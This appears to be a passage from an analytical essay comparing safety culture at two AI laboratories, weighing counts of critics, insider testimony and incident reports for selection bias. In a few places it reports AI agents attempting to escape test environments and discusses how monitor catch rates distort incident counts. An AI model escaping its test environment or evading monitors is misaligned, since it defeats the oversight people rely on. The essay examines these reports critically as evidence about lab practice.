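The careful laboratory has more public critics mainly because it has hired ten times as many people who mind when a test is missing. Fear is a smaller factor. If troubled employees at the careless laboratory spoke as freely as those at the careful one, it would still have only four public critics. Even an honest survey of all staff would rank the two wrongly for the same reason, since 4% of employees are troubled at the careful laboratory and 1.6% at the careless one. The release records rank them correctly because both laboratories are judged by the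 same standard.

The example is hard to apply to OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic hires more people who care about safety, it would probably have more critics, so having only one would count in its favor. But its staff had a lot of money at stake in its stock-market listing, which may have kept some of them quiet.

The ranking also changes with the period and the type of speaker. Of the people mentioned in earlier sections, four spoke publicly in 2026 about leaving Anthropic (Mrinank Sharma, Coxon, Joe Benton and Shaya Zarkesh) and five about leaving OpenAI (Zoë Hitzig, Robinson and the three dismissed researchers). These lists are incomplete, but by this count the two companies look nearly level, or Anthropic looks worse if the dismissals are excluded.

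Movement between the companies also makes them harder to compare. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who left OpenAI around the time of Leike's resignation or in the months after, including cofounder John Schulman, who went to Anthropic. OpenAI could lose that many only because it had hired them. Each researcher who moves to Anthropic lowers the number of likely critics at OpenAI and raises it at Anthropic, even if neither company changes how it works.

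Incident reports have the same weakness as counts of critics. Suppose one laboratory's AI agents try to escape from a test in 10 of every 1,000 runs and its monitors catch 90% of the attempts, while another's agents try in 20 and its monitors catch 20%. The first laboratory would report nine attempts per 1,000 runs and the second four. When Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model had tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs, it gave evidence about the model and also showed that it had checked for such attempts and was willing to publish the result.

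### Comparisons by people who know both staffs

Coxon had worked at both laboratories, so he could compare them directly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and OpenAI's did not. He said this while leaving Anthropic in protest, when he had little reason to flatter it. However, he judged the two companies' conduct to be similar.

People who have worked at both laboratories are a selected group too. Suppose there are 100 of them, 80 who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and 20 who moved the other way, and that 90% of each group prefer the company they moved to. Then 74 of the 100 would prefer Anthropic, even if their preferences had nothing to do with safety. Coxon's later resignation makes him a better witness than most of these people, because he rejected both companies.

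Mowshowitz, who has talked to employees of several laboratories, wrote in October that Anthropic puts considerable effort into its safety culture and that the effort shows, especially among technical staff. He found that talking to them could be very different from talking to people at other laboratories. He considered OpenAI's cultural problems deeper than Anthropic's. But he also thought that even Anthropic's staff fell far short of appreciating the difficulties, and that much of the company did not share its safety culture. He said some employees expected to muddle through because they were better at operations than their rivals.

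Some of these conversations may have taken place at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley. thezvi announced in *AI #188* that he would spend a long weekend there in early October, and explained in *AI #189* that the whole event followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell how many employees he has met, which teams they work on, or how he came to meet them. Employees who attend such a conference or want to talk to a blogger who writes about AI safety are probably more concerned about AI safety than their colleagues. If that gap is larger at one laboratory than at the other, his comparison is biased in an unknown direction.

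Mowshowitz also judges a culture largely by whether people grasp the danger of superintelligence, which is different from whether they complete their tests. He saw no difference between the labs on the shortcoming that troubled Robinson most, writing that OpenAI does not hire experts in everyday safety and that, to his knowledge, neither does Anthropic or Google. His comparison is an informed impression and worth more than a stranger's, but it can't replace a sample.

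A hostile critic agrees with part of it. The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leadership of being misleading and of lobbying against regulation, yet grants that the company has "a strong internal culture" with values close to those of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. The writer probably believes this, since conceding it doesn't help the post's argument. But Coxon, Mowshowitz and the forum writer all take the danger of advanced AI seriously and may have heard Anthropic described this way for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent observations would be.

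Robinson's essay is about OpenAI, but it is not evidence that OpenAI differs from Anthropic, because he called incidents such as the Hugging Face hack "typical of the industry", according to Financial Express. Brundage also wrote that the problem was not OpenAI's alone. The companies' conduct does not clearly distinguish them either. Models from both broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. By November, according to Axios, people at both companies were debating whether to release their strongest models at all.

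A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress leaked in late October and drew new criticism of the company. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who follows the laboratories closely, objected that the bill would let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and that each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic's chief executive conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and the company promised to rewrite part of the draft. In *AI #191*, thezvi thought Anthropic's first explanations made things worse and its later response was better.

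The bill's contents don't depend on which employees choose to speak, but they concern the rules Anthropic wants, not how its staff treat a failed test. Wiblin's complaint that the company promoted the bill privately, in a way that made it hard for insiders to object, is more relevant to safety culture because employees can't challenge a decision they haven't heard about. However, Wiblin also criticized OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same episode and did not rank the three companies.

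Employees who don't speak publicly could provide much better evidence. Mowshowitz mentions that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect its Claude model to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027. If that figure comes from a poll of employees, somebody could also ask them whether they have kept a safety concern to themselves in the past six months, and OpenAI could ask its staff the same question.

On current evidence, concern about catastrophic risk is probably more common among Anthropic's technical staff than among OpenAI's. The evidence does not establish that Anthropic handles hazards better in daily work. To judge that, an outsider would need to compare the same records at both companies, such as what share of required tests staff completed before each release and how quickly they stopped a test after a serious alert.
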